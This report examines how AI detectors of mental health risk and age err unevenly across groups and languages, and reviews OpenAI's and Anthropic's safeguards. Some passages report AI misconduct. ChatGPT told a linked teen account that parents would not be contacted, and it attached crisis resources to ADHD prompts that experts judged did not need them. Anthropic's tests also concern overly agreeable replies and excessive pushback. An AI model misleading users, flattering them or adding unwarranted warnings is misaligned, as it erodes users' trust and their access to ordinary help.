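Groups can express the same condition differently. *Ability to detect depression in ethnic minority groups* (Ronaldson, Ramasawmy and colleagues, 2026) used data from UK Biobank, a study of about half a million volunteers. Among participants with a history of depression, Black participants' odds of reporting prolonged sadness, one of the two core symptoms in the standard definition, were about half those of white participants. Black and South Asian participants were also more likely to have a form of depression with mainly physical symptoms. A detector that looks for sadness could miss someone who writes only about exhaustion and a poor appetite.

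Reference labels can reflect the bias of the people or methods that produced them. In the same study, health records and questionnaires identified lifetime depression in 24.1% of white participants and 15.1% of Black participants. Some of that gap may be real, but Ronaldson and colleagues suspect that the usual methods miss more cases in some minority groups.

A detector can look fairer than it is if the labels used to score it miss more cases in one group than in another. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups are depressed, and medical records identify 80 in the first group and 40 in the second. A detector that reproduced the records perfectly would have a reported sensitivity of 100% in both groups, but its true sensitivity would be 80% in the first and 40% in the second.

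Groups also differ in how common a condition is. If it is rarer in one group, a smaller share of that group's flags will be correct, even when sensitivity and specificity are the same for both groups. Groups differ, too, in how much of their writing a model has learned from. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) notes that research on detecting mental health problems has concentrated on English, and it tests models on depression and suicidal thoughts in Arabic, Bengali, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and Thai.

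### Depression and distress

The best-known evidence of a racial difference predates today's chatbots. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade et al., 2024) studied the Facebook posts of 868 Americans who had filled in a depression questionnaire. Half were Black and half were white, and the study matched the two groups by age and gender.

White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often. Black participants used these words more overall, but their use did not increase with depression. A detector that counted these words would therefore tend to flag Black users whether or not they were depressed. Language about worthlessness and feeling like an outsider also increased with depression, but only among white participants.

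The researchers then trained models to predict how severe each person's depression was. The table gives the correlation between predicted and reported severity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Posts used for training | Tested on white participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants' | 0.20 | 0.13 |

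A correlation of 0.39 means that the predictions account for about 15% of the variation in severity, while 0.13 means less than 2%. Training on Black participants' posts did not help, so a shortage of such posts in the usual training data can't fully explain the gap. Rai told Penn Today that models might need more data to learn how Black people express depression, or that Black people might not show signs of it on social media.

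*Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* (De Freitas, 2024) questioned how far the result applies, arguing that Facebook is a public place where Black users may have particular reasons to hide mental illness. They might say more to a chatbot, and a longer conversation would give a model more context. No study appears to have tested this objection by repeating the comparison on private chatbot conversations.

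Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, pointed out that the model trained on Black participants' posts did better on white participants, although models usually do best on people like those in their training data. This result may be chance, because with 434 people in each group, correlations of 0.20 and 0.13 are too close to tell apart. The gap between 0.39 and 0.13 is much too large to explain that way. Wang also thought the researchers should have fine-tuned their language model before concluding that the signs were absent.

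*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) reports mixed results from testing language models on transcripts of clinical interviews. A small fine-tuned model identified 71% of the depressed white participants, 46% of the depressed African Americans and none of the depressed Hispanic participants. GPT-4o-mini, which received one labelled example instead of fine-tuning, did best on African Americans, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.84, compared with 0.69 for Hispanic participants and 0.66 for white participants.

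The disadvantage for Black participants doesn't appear with every model. But the data included only nine depressed African Americans and three depressed Hispanic participants, so detecting depression in one more of those three Hispanic participants would have raised that group's sensitivity by 33 percentage points.

Accuracy can also vary with language and age. In *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could tell whether short spoken answers in English, Spanish and Dutch came from people with mild or more severe depression symptoms. Accuracy differed noticeably between the languages, and age affected it more consistently than gender did. The answers averaged only about 30 words, and the models, such as BERT and GPT-2, were much older than those in current chatbots.

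A model can judge the same content differently depending on the language it is written in. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B the same social media posts in English and in Chinese translation. Both models underestimated the severity of depression more often in Chinese. They were also slightly worse in Chinese at spotting remarks that stigmatise mental illness. GPT-4o found 47% of these in English and 43% in Chinese.

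The posts were translations, so differences in how Chinese speakers describe depression can't explain this result. Those differences could make the problem better or worse for real Chinese users.

Error rates can differ between dialects of a single language. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested emotion detectors on Los Angeles tweets with varying amounts of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). SpanEmo, a popular model, wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets with little or no AAVE and 60% of those with more. GPT-4o-mini made fewer such errors overall, but it still made them 2.8 times as often on AAVE and missed joy four times as often.

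For the AAVE tweets, the reference labels came only from African American annotators who speak the dialect. Annotators who don't speak it saw more disgust in these tweets, and swearing influenced their labels more. The models' labels for anger, disgust and joy agreed more closely with the non-speakers' labels than with the reference labels, so the models would probably have looked more accurate if only non-speakers had labeled the tweets.

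The tweets date from 2010 to 2014, and only three annotators spoke AAVE. Anger is different from distress, so these figures are not error rates for a crisis detector. But a system that misclassified AAVE in the same way could wrongly flag its speakers as a danger to others.

### Suicide risk across languages

*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) studied calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention line. Software at the helpline transcribed the calls and removed names, and a language model later translated the transcripts into English. The researchers fine-tuned models to recognise high-risk calls, in which an operator had recorded that the caller had a suicide method, an intention to act or a plan. The test set contained 60 calls.

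| | English model | Arabic model |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk calls found, of 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Other calls wrongly flagged, of 42 | 6 | 3 |
| Sensitivity, with 95% confidence interval | 89% (67–97%) | 67% (44–84%) |

The intervals overlap too much to show that the English model was more sensitive. A paired comparison would be more precise, because both models classified the same calls, but it could not show a difference either. In the best case for the English model, it found all 12 calls that the Arabic model found, plus four more. If the models were equally sensitive, four such disagreements would all favour the same model one time in eight.

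The English model may also have had a lower effective threshold, since it flagged 22 calls and the Arabic model flagged 15. The models were almost equally good at ranking high-risk calls above the others, with areas under the curve of 0.93 and 0.91, which fits this explanation.

The two models differed in specialisation as well as language. The English one was Llama 70B, a general-purpose model, and the Arabic one was AceGPT 70B, which specialises in Arabic. AceGPT found 12 of the high-risk calls in each language, while Llama found 16 in English but only 10 in Arabic. Fine-tuning mattered more than language. Without it, AceGPT found none of the 18 high-risk calls in Arabic.

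The study compares languages and models on the same callers, so it can't show whether detectors work less well for Arabic speakers than for English speakers. The labels were operators' ratings, and the researchers did not measure how accurately the software transcribed the calls. Typed chat would avoid transcription errors, but people may write about suicide differently from how they speak about it.

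Small samples limit the evidence on how error rates in suicide risk prediction differ by race. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports that some models had a sensitivity of zero for Black patients. But one test included only one Black patient who had attempted suicide, so sensitivity could only be 0% or 100%, and another test included twelve such patients.

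### Psychosis, cognitive impairment and age

No study appears to have measured whether the error rates of a chat-based psychosis detector vary by race or dialect. There is reason to expect that they do, because Dorn and colleagues cite evidence that speech recognition and grammar software make more mistakes on African American Vernacular English (AAVE). "She a nurse" is a correct sentence in AAVE, but software trained on standard English may treat it as incomplete. A psychosis measure that relied on this software could mistake dialect for disorganised speech. Typing would avoid the speech recognition errors but not the grammar errors.

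Psychosis measures don't transfer easily between languages, as He and colleagues found with English, Danish and Chinese texts. Diagnoses may add bias too. American clinicians diagnose schizophrenia more often in Black patients than in white ones, and researchers have long suspected that misdiagnosis explains part of the gap. A detector trained on those diagnoses would learn the same mistakes.

The clearest evidence of bias in detecting cognitive impairment concerns the tests that supply the reference labels. In the British study described earlier, almost half of the cognitively healthy people from ethnic minorities failed a widely used test. A detector that reproduced the test's results perfectly would wrongly flag all of those who failed, but researchers who scored it against the test would report a specificity of 100%.

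No study appears to have measured how often a detector mistakes limited schooling or a second language for dementia in typed chat.

There also seem to be no measured error rates for the three groups of adults whom an age detector might most easily mistake for children. An adult with an intellectual disability may live with her parents, follow a college timetable and need permission to go out. An autistic man may write at length about a cartoon that the detector associates with children. An adult learning English may ask for help with homework in short, simple sentences.

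University students are slightly better covered because the Chinese benchmark of implied age included them among its adults, but the published results do not include a separate error rate for them.

Some groups may also find the same mistake harder to correct. An adult with an intellectual disability who is wrongly flagged as a minor may have no passport or driving licence, or may need help with an online identity check. If so, she could stay in a teen version much longer than a student who is wrongly flagged in the same way.

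### Why some error rates have to differ

Even an unbiased detector with perfect labels usually cannot equalize every error rate across groups. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, TPR the true positive rate (sensitivity), and FPR the false positive rate (1 − specificity).

In a group of N people, the detector makes N × p × TPR correct flags and N × (1 − p) × FPR false ones. The ratio of false flags to correct ones is also (1 − PPV) / PPV, so

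(1 − PPV) / PPV = ((1 − p) × FPR) / (p × TPR)

Rearranging this gives a relation that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017 in a study of tools for predicting reoffending:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a positive predictive value of 0.5 in each of two groups of 10,000 people. In Group A, 2% are vulnerable, so the detector makes 160 correct flags and 160 false ones. It therefore wrongly flags 160 of the 9,800 people who aren't vulnerable, a false positive rate of 1.6%. In Group B, 1% are vulnerable, so it makes 80 correct flags and wrongly flags 80 of the other 9,900 people, a rate of 0.8%. Someone who isn't vulnerable is about twice as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B.

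An operator could aim to equalise a different pair of rates, but the third would then differ.

| Rates kept equal | Sensitivity, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Positive predictive value, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and predictive value | 80%, 80% | 1.6%, 0.8% | 50%, 50% |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | 80%, 80% | 1.6%, 1.6% | 50%, 33% |
| False positive rate and predictive value | 40%, 80% | 0.8%, 0.8% | 50%, 50% |

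Equal sensitivity gives vulnerable people in both groups the same chance of help. Equal false positive rates give people who aren't vulnerable the same chance of being wrongly flagged in either group, and equal predictive values let a reviewer trust a flag equally in either group. An operator might reasonably prioritize equal sensitivity for a helpline banner, which does little harm when shown by mistake, and equal false positive rates for a response that could involve the police.

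The conflict disappears if the groups have the same base rate or the detector makes no errors. It also matters less as the detector improves. If the positive predictive value rose to 0.9 in both groups, with sensitivity still at 0.8, the false positive rates would fall to about 0.18% and 0.09%. Group A's rate would still be about twice Group B's, but the difference would be less than one person in a thousand.

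Many real disparities in error rates are larger than differences in prevalence require, or go the opposite way. In the interview study by Junias and colleagues, 27% of the women and 19% of the men were depressed. If GPT-4o-mini had equal sensitivity and predictive value for both groups, its false positive rate would be lower for men because fewer of them were depressed. But the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 36% of the men who weren't depressed, compared with 23% of such women. It also detected 74% of the depressed men, compared with 81% of the depressed women.

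Poor data, biased labels and misread dialect can all cause gaps in error rates like this, and Chouldechova's relation does not prevent an operator from reducing these gaps. A reported difference in base rates, such as the one in the UK Biobank figures for depression, may itself come from biased labels, so it is weak evidence that a disparity is unavoidable.

### What might reduce the gaps

An operator can set a different threshold for each group. If a detector's scores are too low for Arabic messages, a lower threshold for Arabic would find more people in danger. Language is the easiest basis for separate thresholds because the system can recognise it from the messages alone. Setting thresholds by race would require knowing each user's race and might break anti-discrimination law.

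If scores are calibrated in every group and each type of error does the same harm in every group, a single threshold minimises total harm. Separate thresholds could equalise one error rate between groups, but only by increasing that total. Changing the threshold also cannot compensate for a score that carries little information, such as one with a correlation of 0.13. Lowering it would find more depressed people mainly by flagging more people overall.

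Developers can also change how they train a model. Junias and colleagues tried two methods on their fine-tuned model. One concentrates on the group the model currently performs worst on, and the other penalises gaps between groups. Each table cell gives the share of depressed participants found, then the share of other participants wrongly flagged. The second share is calculated from the published sensitivity and balanced accuracy.

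| Training | Hispanic | African American | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0%, 0% | 46%, 4% | 71%, 20% |
| Focus on the worst-served group | 88%, 31% | 74%, 29% | 63%, 33% |
| Penalty for gaps | 100%, 84% | 98%, 85% | 98%, 84% |

The penalty made the groups almost equal only because the model flagged nearly everyone. The researchers' fairness score was still close to perfect because it compared only sensitivity. Focusing on the worst-served group was a better compromise, though it increased false flags in all three groups and found fewer of the depressed white participants. Telling GPT-4o-mini to treat people equally did not consistently narrow the racial gaps.

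More varied training text has had a small effect so far. Dorn and colleagues tested Latimer, a GPT model fine-tuned on sources such as oral histories and community publications. It wrongly detected anger 2.6 times as often on AAVE, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4o-mini.

Better labels would improve both training and testing. Annotators who spoke AAVE agreed with one another about anger more than outsiders did (0.71 versus 0.50, corrected for chance), which suggests that they were responding to real signals in the text. But three people can't represent all speakers of the dialect, so a developer would need to recruit more.

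In UK Biobank, Black and South Asian participants more often left the question about thoughts of death blank. Counting a blank as "no" would miss more cases in those groups. Ma and colleagues avoided this by excluding calls when a missing answer left the risk category unclear.

Publishing error rates by group would let outsiders see the gaps, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish them for its detectors. The rates would need counts and confidence intervals, and rare conditions require large samples. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a sensitivity of 89% from one of 67%, an auditor would need about 54 genuine cases in each group. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicide risk, finding that many cases would mean labelling more than 100,000 randomly chosen messages per group.

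An auditor also has to know which group each user belongs to. Most chatbots don't ask about race, disability or first language, and guessing them from conversations would create another sensitive profile with its own errors. Dorn and colleagues instead scored each tweet for features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), so they could compare error rates by dialect without identifying any writer's race. Dialect is an imperfect substitute for race, because many African Americans don't write in AAVE and some other people do.

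Volunteers can supply missing details such as their age and gender. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed companion chatbot conversations from people who had also reported both. The study examined the chatbots' replies rather than detection errors, but an auditor could use the same approach. It left non-binary users out of the gender comparison because there were too few. People who fear discrimination may also be the least willing to share their conversations, so an audit of volunteers could miss the users for whom a detector is least accurate.

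## Responses that make errors less costly

An operator can set several thresholds on the same score because the cost of an error depends on the response. The table applies the cost rule to a score for suicidal thoughts, using illustrative ratios.

| Response | Harm of a miss, compared with a needless response | Chance needed | Can the user see and undo it? | What a wrong flag does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
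| Gentler tone | 1,000 times | 0.1% | Hard to notice, but the user can ask for another tone | Makes a reply oddly careful |
| Direct question | 500 times | 0.2% | Yes, by answering or ignoring it | Interrupts, and may seem intrusive |
| Helpline banner | 200 times | 0.5% | Yes, by dismissing it | Takes a few seconds |
| Human review | 50 times | 2% | Usually neither | Lets a stranger read a private conversation |
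| Restricted content | 10 times | 9% | Often visible, but undoing it may take an appeal | Blocks legitimate requests |
| Notice to a relative | Equal | 50% | Visible if the service tells the user, but irreversible | Reveals a private matter and causes alarm |

Suppose a detector estimates a 1% chance that the writer of "exam tomorrow, mum won't let me out, I can't do this anymore" has suicidal thoughts. That is enough to justify a gentler tone, a question and a banner. Suppose the assistant then asks about suicide, and that half of people with suicidal thoughts would say yes, as would 2% of everyone else. A "yes" raises the chance to about 20%, which justifies human review and some restrictions but not a call to the writer's mother. A "no" lowers it only to about 0.5%, so the banner is still reasonable.

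### What Anthropic and OpenAI do

Anthropic responds to signs of suicidal thoughts mainly with a banner that users can dismiss. Through the banner, users can chat, call or look up local resources, using helplines provided by ThroughLine, a company that maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries. Common Sense Media's *Claude*, an assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, found that users could call or text the US crisis line 988 from within the app.

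Anthropic does not appear to have published error rates for the classifier behind the banner, or how often the banner appears. For Claude's own replies, it reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of clearly risky single messages and refused 0.075% of harmless ones. In longer conversations, the model responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios. The test messages and scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic has since released several newer models, so these figures are weak evidence about how Claude performs today.

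How long a protective response stays in effect also affects how much harm an error does. Claude refused to give testers information about harmful substances after they had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, but gave it when they opened a new chat. This reset would help a novelist who had been wrongly flagged, but it could also remove protection from someone in danger.

In October 2025, OpenAI said it had begun rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The Decoder describes a "safety router" that sends emotional requests to more restrictive models. If the router misclassifies a user, the conversation continues, but the answer comes from a model the user didn't choose. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often the router makes this error.

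OpenAI can also alert a parent whose account is linked to their teenager's. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers check serious concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before the company sends a notice. The notice describes the type of concern without including any of the conversation.

OpenAI also alerts parents when it bans a teenager's account for violent activity, though it says its review process for those cases may differ. According to a July 2026 update to *자녀 보호 기능 소개* (2025), the Korean version of OpenAI's parental controls announcement, these alerts should not apply to fiction, gaming, discussion of the news or general anger.

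Common Sense Media's tests of new accounts produced no alerts, but its tests over several weeks on two accounts registered to 13-year-olds did. Before ChatGPT for Teens launched, testers sent 990 prompts from one account, including 541 that psychiatrists had judged to warrant crisis resources. The parent received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from the other account, including 251 that warranted crisis resources. This produced two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the relevant topic.

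Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a disclosure is. But the older accounts had also been linked for longer, so OpenAI's three-hour wait after linking may explain part of the difference. Human review makes the cause harder to identify, since either the classifier or a reviewer could have rejected a case.

OpenAI launched Trusted Contact in May 2026. Adults who opt in choose a contact, who has a week to accept the invitation. If the system flags a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Human reviewers then check the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour.

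In September 2026, NPR (2026) found the feature hard to discover. A new user received no prompt to set it up, and when she asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, the chatbot said she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers, and said the feature did not yet work in voice mode.

OpenAI has treated danger to others differently from self-harm. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations* quotes the company's August 2025 policy, which allowed reviewers to refer cases to the police if they involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The company said it was not then referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Altman later promised that OpenAI would contact the authorities in some cases where a user under 18 was suicidal.

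### Asking the user

Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005) tested some people's worry that asking about suicide could put the idea in someone's head. In *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs*, they randomly assigned 2,342 pupils at six New York high schools to take a survey with or without questions about suicide. Distress did not differ significantly between the groups, either straight afterwards or two days later. In the later survey, 4.7% of pupils who had answered the suicide questions reported suicidal thoughts since the first survey, compared with 3.9% of the others, and this difference was not significant either. Among pupils who were depressed or had attempted suicide before, those who answered the questions seemed, if anything, to do slightly better.

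Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014) reached a similar conclusion in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* None of the 13 studies they reviewed found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts after people answered such questions.

This is good evidence that a single, direct question is usually safe. But researchers and clinicians asked the questions in these studies, often with help available, whereas a chatbot might ask the same person every evening. Average results could also hide a few people who felt worse.

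ChatGPT asked teenagers fewer questions after ChatGPT for Teens launched. Before the launch, almost all of its replies to prompts that warranted a crisis response contained at least one question, often a safety check. Afterward, 13% did. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teen settings may not be the cause. One test message asked how someone could make something look like an accident. A crime writer and a suicidal teenager could both send it, and asking why they wanted to know would help tell them apart.

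Asking works less well for age, because a child who wants the adult response has a reason to lie. In Common Sense Media's tests, Claude often asked users their age before discussing sensitive topics, but not consistently. If a user falsely claimed to be an adult, Claude could also store that claim in the user's profile.

Psychosis can stop people from recognising that they are ill, so they may sincerely say "I'm fine" when they aren't. They may also take back what they said. A tester posing as a 13-year-old told ChatGPT about hearing voices and going three days without sleep, then claimed to be joking and asked it to forget everything. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. If the tester had really been joking, deleting the record would have corrected an error. Keeping a temporary note of the disclosure and asking again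 about sleep would have been safer.

People with dementia may not notice their own decline, and healthy people may worry about ordinary forgetfulness. The earlier chatbot interviews about everyday life predicted how people rated their own thinking better than they predicted test performance. For cognitive impairment, asking whether a reply was clear, or having the user explain an important decision in their own words, would be more useful than asking users to assess themselves.

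### Protections for everyone

A service can avoid classification errors by giving everyone the same protection. For example, if a user says aircraft are stealing their thoughts, an assistant can refuse to confirm it whether the user is psychotic, joking or writing a novel, provided it still helps with the novel. A permanent link to helplines also works without a detector. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer Trusted Contact to all users before an emergency. That would also reach people who hide their distress.

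Simple rules can still miss people. OpenAI added break reminders for long sessions, but Common Sense Media's testers saw none when they sent nearly 400 prompts in three-hour sessions spread over several chats. They received only two reminders, both in single conversations of more than 150 messages.

Capable adults may find some protections irritating when they apply to everyone. Anthropic had several models continue older conversations in which Claude might have been too agreeable. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately in 37% of them, compared with 10% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic says it trained Haiku to push back more, but found that this could feel excessive to users. It says it reduced this tendency in Opus. Anthropic did not select the conversations for inappropriate earlier replies, so the percentages don't measure how often the models corrected mistakes.

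Clearer writing might do less harm to capable adults who are misclassified as vulnerable, provided it doesn't leave out information. For example, a reply about a pension can use ordinary words and still mention every charge. Shorter replies are not necessarily clearer. After ChatGPT for Teens launched, replies to mental health prompts were about half as long on average, but their reading level rose from roughly US eighth grade to tenth grade (about age 13 to 15).

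Showing crisis resources to everyone could teach people to ignore them. In the same tests, ChatGPT offered resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the experts thought none of the prompts warranted them. Meanwhile, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77% for prompts about suicide and self-harm.

A service can also give everyone its child protections, as California's law allows. Common Sense Media similarly recommends that ChatGPT treat anyone not verified as an adult as underage. Adults could then lift the restrictions by proving their age, but those without documents, or with good reasons to remain anonymous, could not.

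### When the evidence is thin

A detector can abstain instead of choosing between "minor" and "adult". Suppose missing a minor costs 10 units of harm, wrongly restricting an adult costs 1, and asking someone's age costs 0.2 in annoyance and lost privacy. If p is the chance that the user is a minor and everyone answers truthfully, the expected costs are:

no restriction = 10p

restriction = 1 − p

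asking = 0.2

Asking a user's age does the least expected harm when the probability p that the user is a minor is between 2% and 80%. If 10% of a service's users are minors, the operator should therefore ask any user whose messages give no clues about their age.

If half of minors claim to be adults, asking costs 0.2 + 5p, because the service still misses half of the minors it asks. Asking has the lowest cost only when p is between 4% and about 13%. If three quarters lie, that range shrinks to between 8% and 9.4%, and the user who gives no clues should start in the restricted version. An identity check would be harder to fool, but it would cost adults more than 0.2 units.

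In Common Sense Media's tests, Claude sometimes treated users who avoided a question about their age as teenagers and adjusted its replies, but this did not carry over to a new chat. An adult who kept their age private would get more cautious answers for only one conversation, but a child could also avoid those answers by starting a new chat.

In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promises to automatically place people in the teen version if they say they are 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. But accounts that Common Sense Media registered to 19-year-olds stayed in the adult version while testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about middle school, puberty and needing lifts from their parents. When testers said they were 13, ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies.

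OpenAI may have meant an age stated at sign-up, and a week might be too short for its account-level prediction to change. Still, the service could have temporarily restricted those conversations while it gathered more evidence. That would have protected a real 13-year-old without locking an adult's whole account because of one sentence.

### How many reviewers a detector needs

Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a week, 10,000 of which involve a serious risk of suicide, and its detector flags 90% of those. Each reviewer spends 30 hours a week reading flagged conversations, at five minutes each, and so can check 360 a week. The number of reviewers the service needs depends heavily on the detector's false positive rate.

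| False positive rate | Flags a week | Share of flags that are correct | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 90% | 28 |
| 0.1% | 18,990 | 47% | 53 |
| 1% | 108,900 | 8% | 303 |
| 5% | 508,500 | 2% | 1,413 |

Quick decisions require spare staff. At a false positive rate of 1%, about 648 flags arrive in an average hour, enough to occupy 54 reviewers. If twice as many arrived in one evening hour, the same 54 reviewers would have 648 still unread at the end of it. The next flag would wait about an hour before anyone read it, too long to meet a one-hour target like OpenAI's.

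Human review doesn't remove every mistake. At a false positive rate of 1%, reviewers who correctly judged 95% of genuine cases and 95% of false flags would approve 8,550 correct notices and 4,995 mistaken ones. About 37% of the relatives notified would be worrying about someone who was not at serious risk. Asking the user first, or requiring a second reviewer, would reduce that share but delay help for people in danger.

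About 1.5 million OpenAI users show signs of suicidal planning each week. Spending five minutes reviewing each one would take 125,000 hours, or about 4,200 reviewers working 30 hours a week. OpenAI describes its team as small, so it probably reviews only a small fraction of these cases.

Making alerts optional reduces the number of reviews, because OpenAI can notify only a parent or contact who has accepted the role. But it also leaves many people out. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which could make them reluctant to name a contact.

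### Notice, correction and appeal

People can't correct a flag if they don't know about it. Before reviewers decide, OpenAI tells an adult user that it may contact their trusted person, so the user has a chance to speak to that person first. Teenagers may be misled. In one test, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old's account that it would not contact parents, although the account was linked to a parent's and notifications were on. A teenager who relied on that answer could feel betrayed when an alert arrived.

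The person who receives a notice also needs to know that it could be wrong. OpenAI warns trusted contacts that its systems may misinterpret a conversation, and its sample notice says only that the user discussed suicide in a way that "may indicate a serious safety concern". The alerts Common Sense Media received did not say when the conversation took place. Without a time, a parent can't tell whether the danger is immediate, and the teenager can't easily work out which messages to explain.

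Users can withdraw from these features, but not always privately. According to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, OpenAI notifies a trusted contact when a user removes them. It also notifies a parent if a teenager unlinks their accounts. These notices discourage teenagers from quietly disabling a protection they need, but they can also expose a wrongly flagged user to more questions.

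Some errors are easier to reverse. Adults mistakenly placed in ChatGPT's teen version can verify their age and should regain full access within an hour of confirmation. Claude's users can view, edit or delete the profile it keeps of them, so adults can remove a mistaken age without submitting an identity document, but teenagers can also remove a correct one.

An operator could limit that loophole by letting users correct low-stakes guesses immediately but requiring evidence to remove protections meant for children. It could also keep an account open during an appeal and restrict only content that would be dangerous for a child. Successful appeals would help the operator measure its false positives, although they would not include people who never notice a restriction.

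A mistaken notice to a relative is hard to correct. OpenAI tells parents to contact support with questions about an alert, but its instructions include no procedure for a teenager to contest an alert or for the company to retract one. Even if OpenAI later told the parent that its reviewers had changed their minds, the teenager might still have to explain the conversation.
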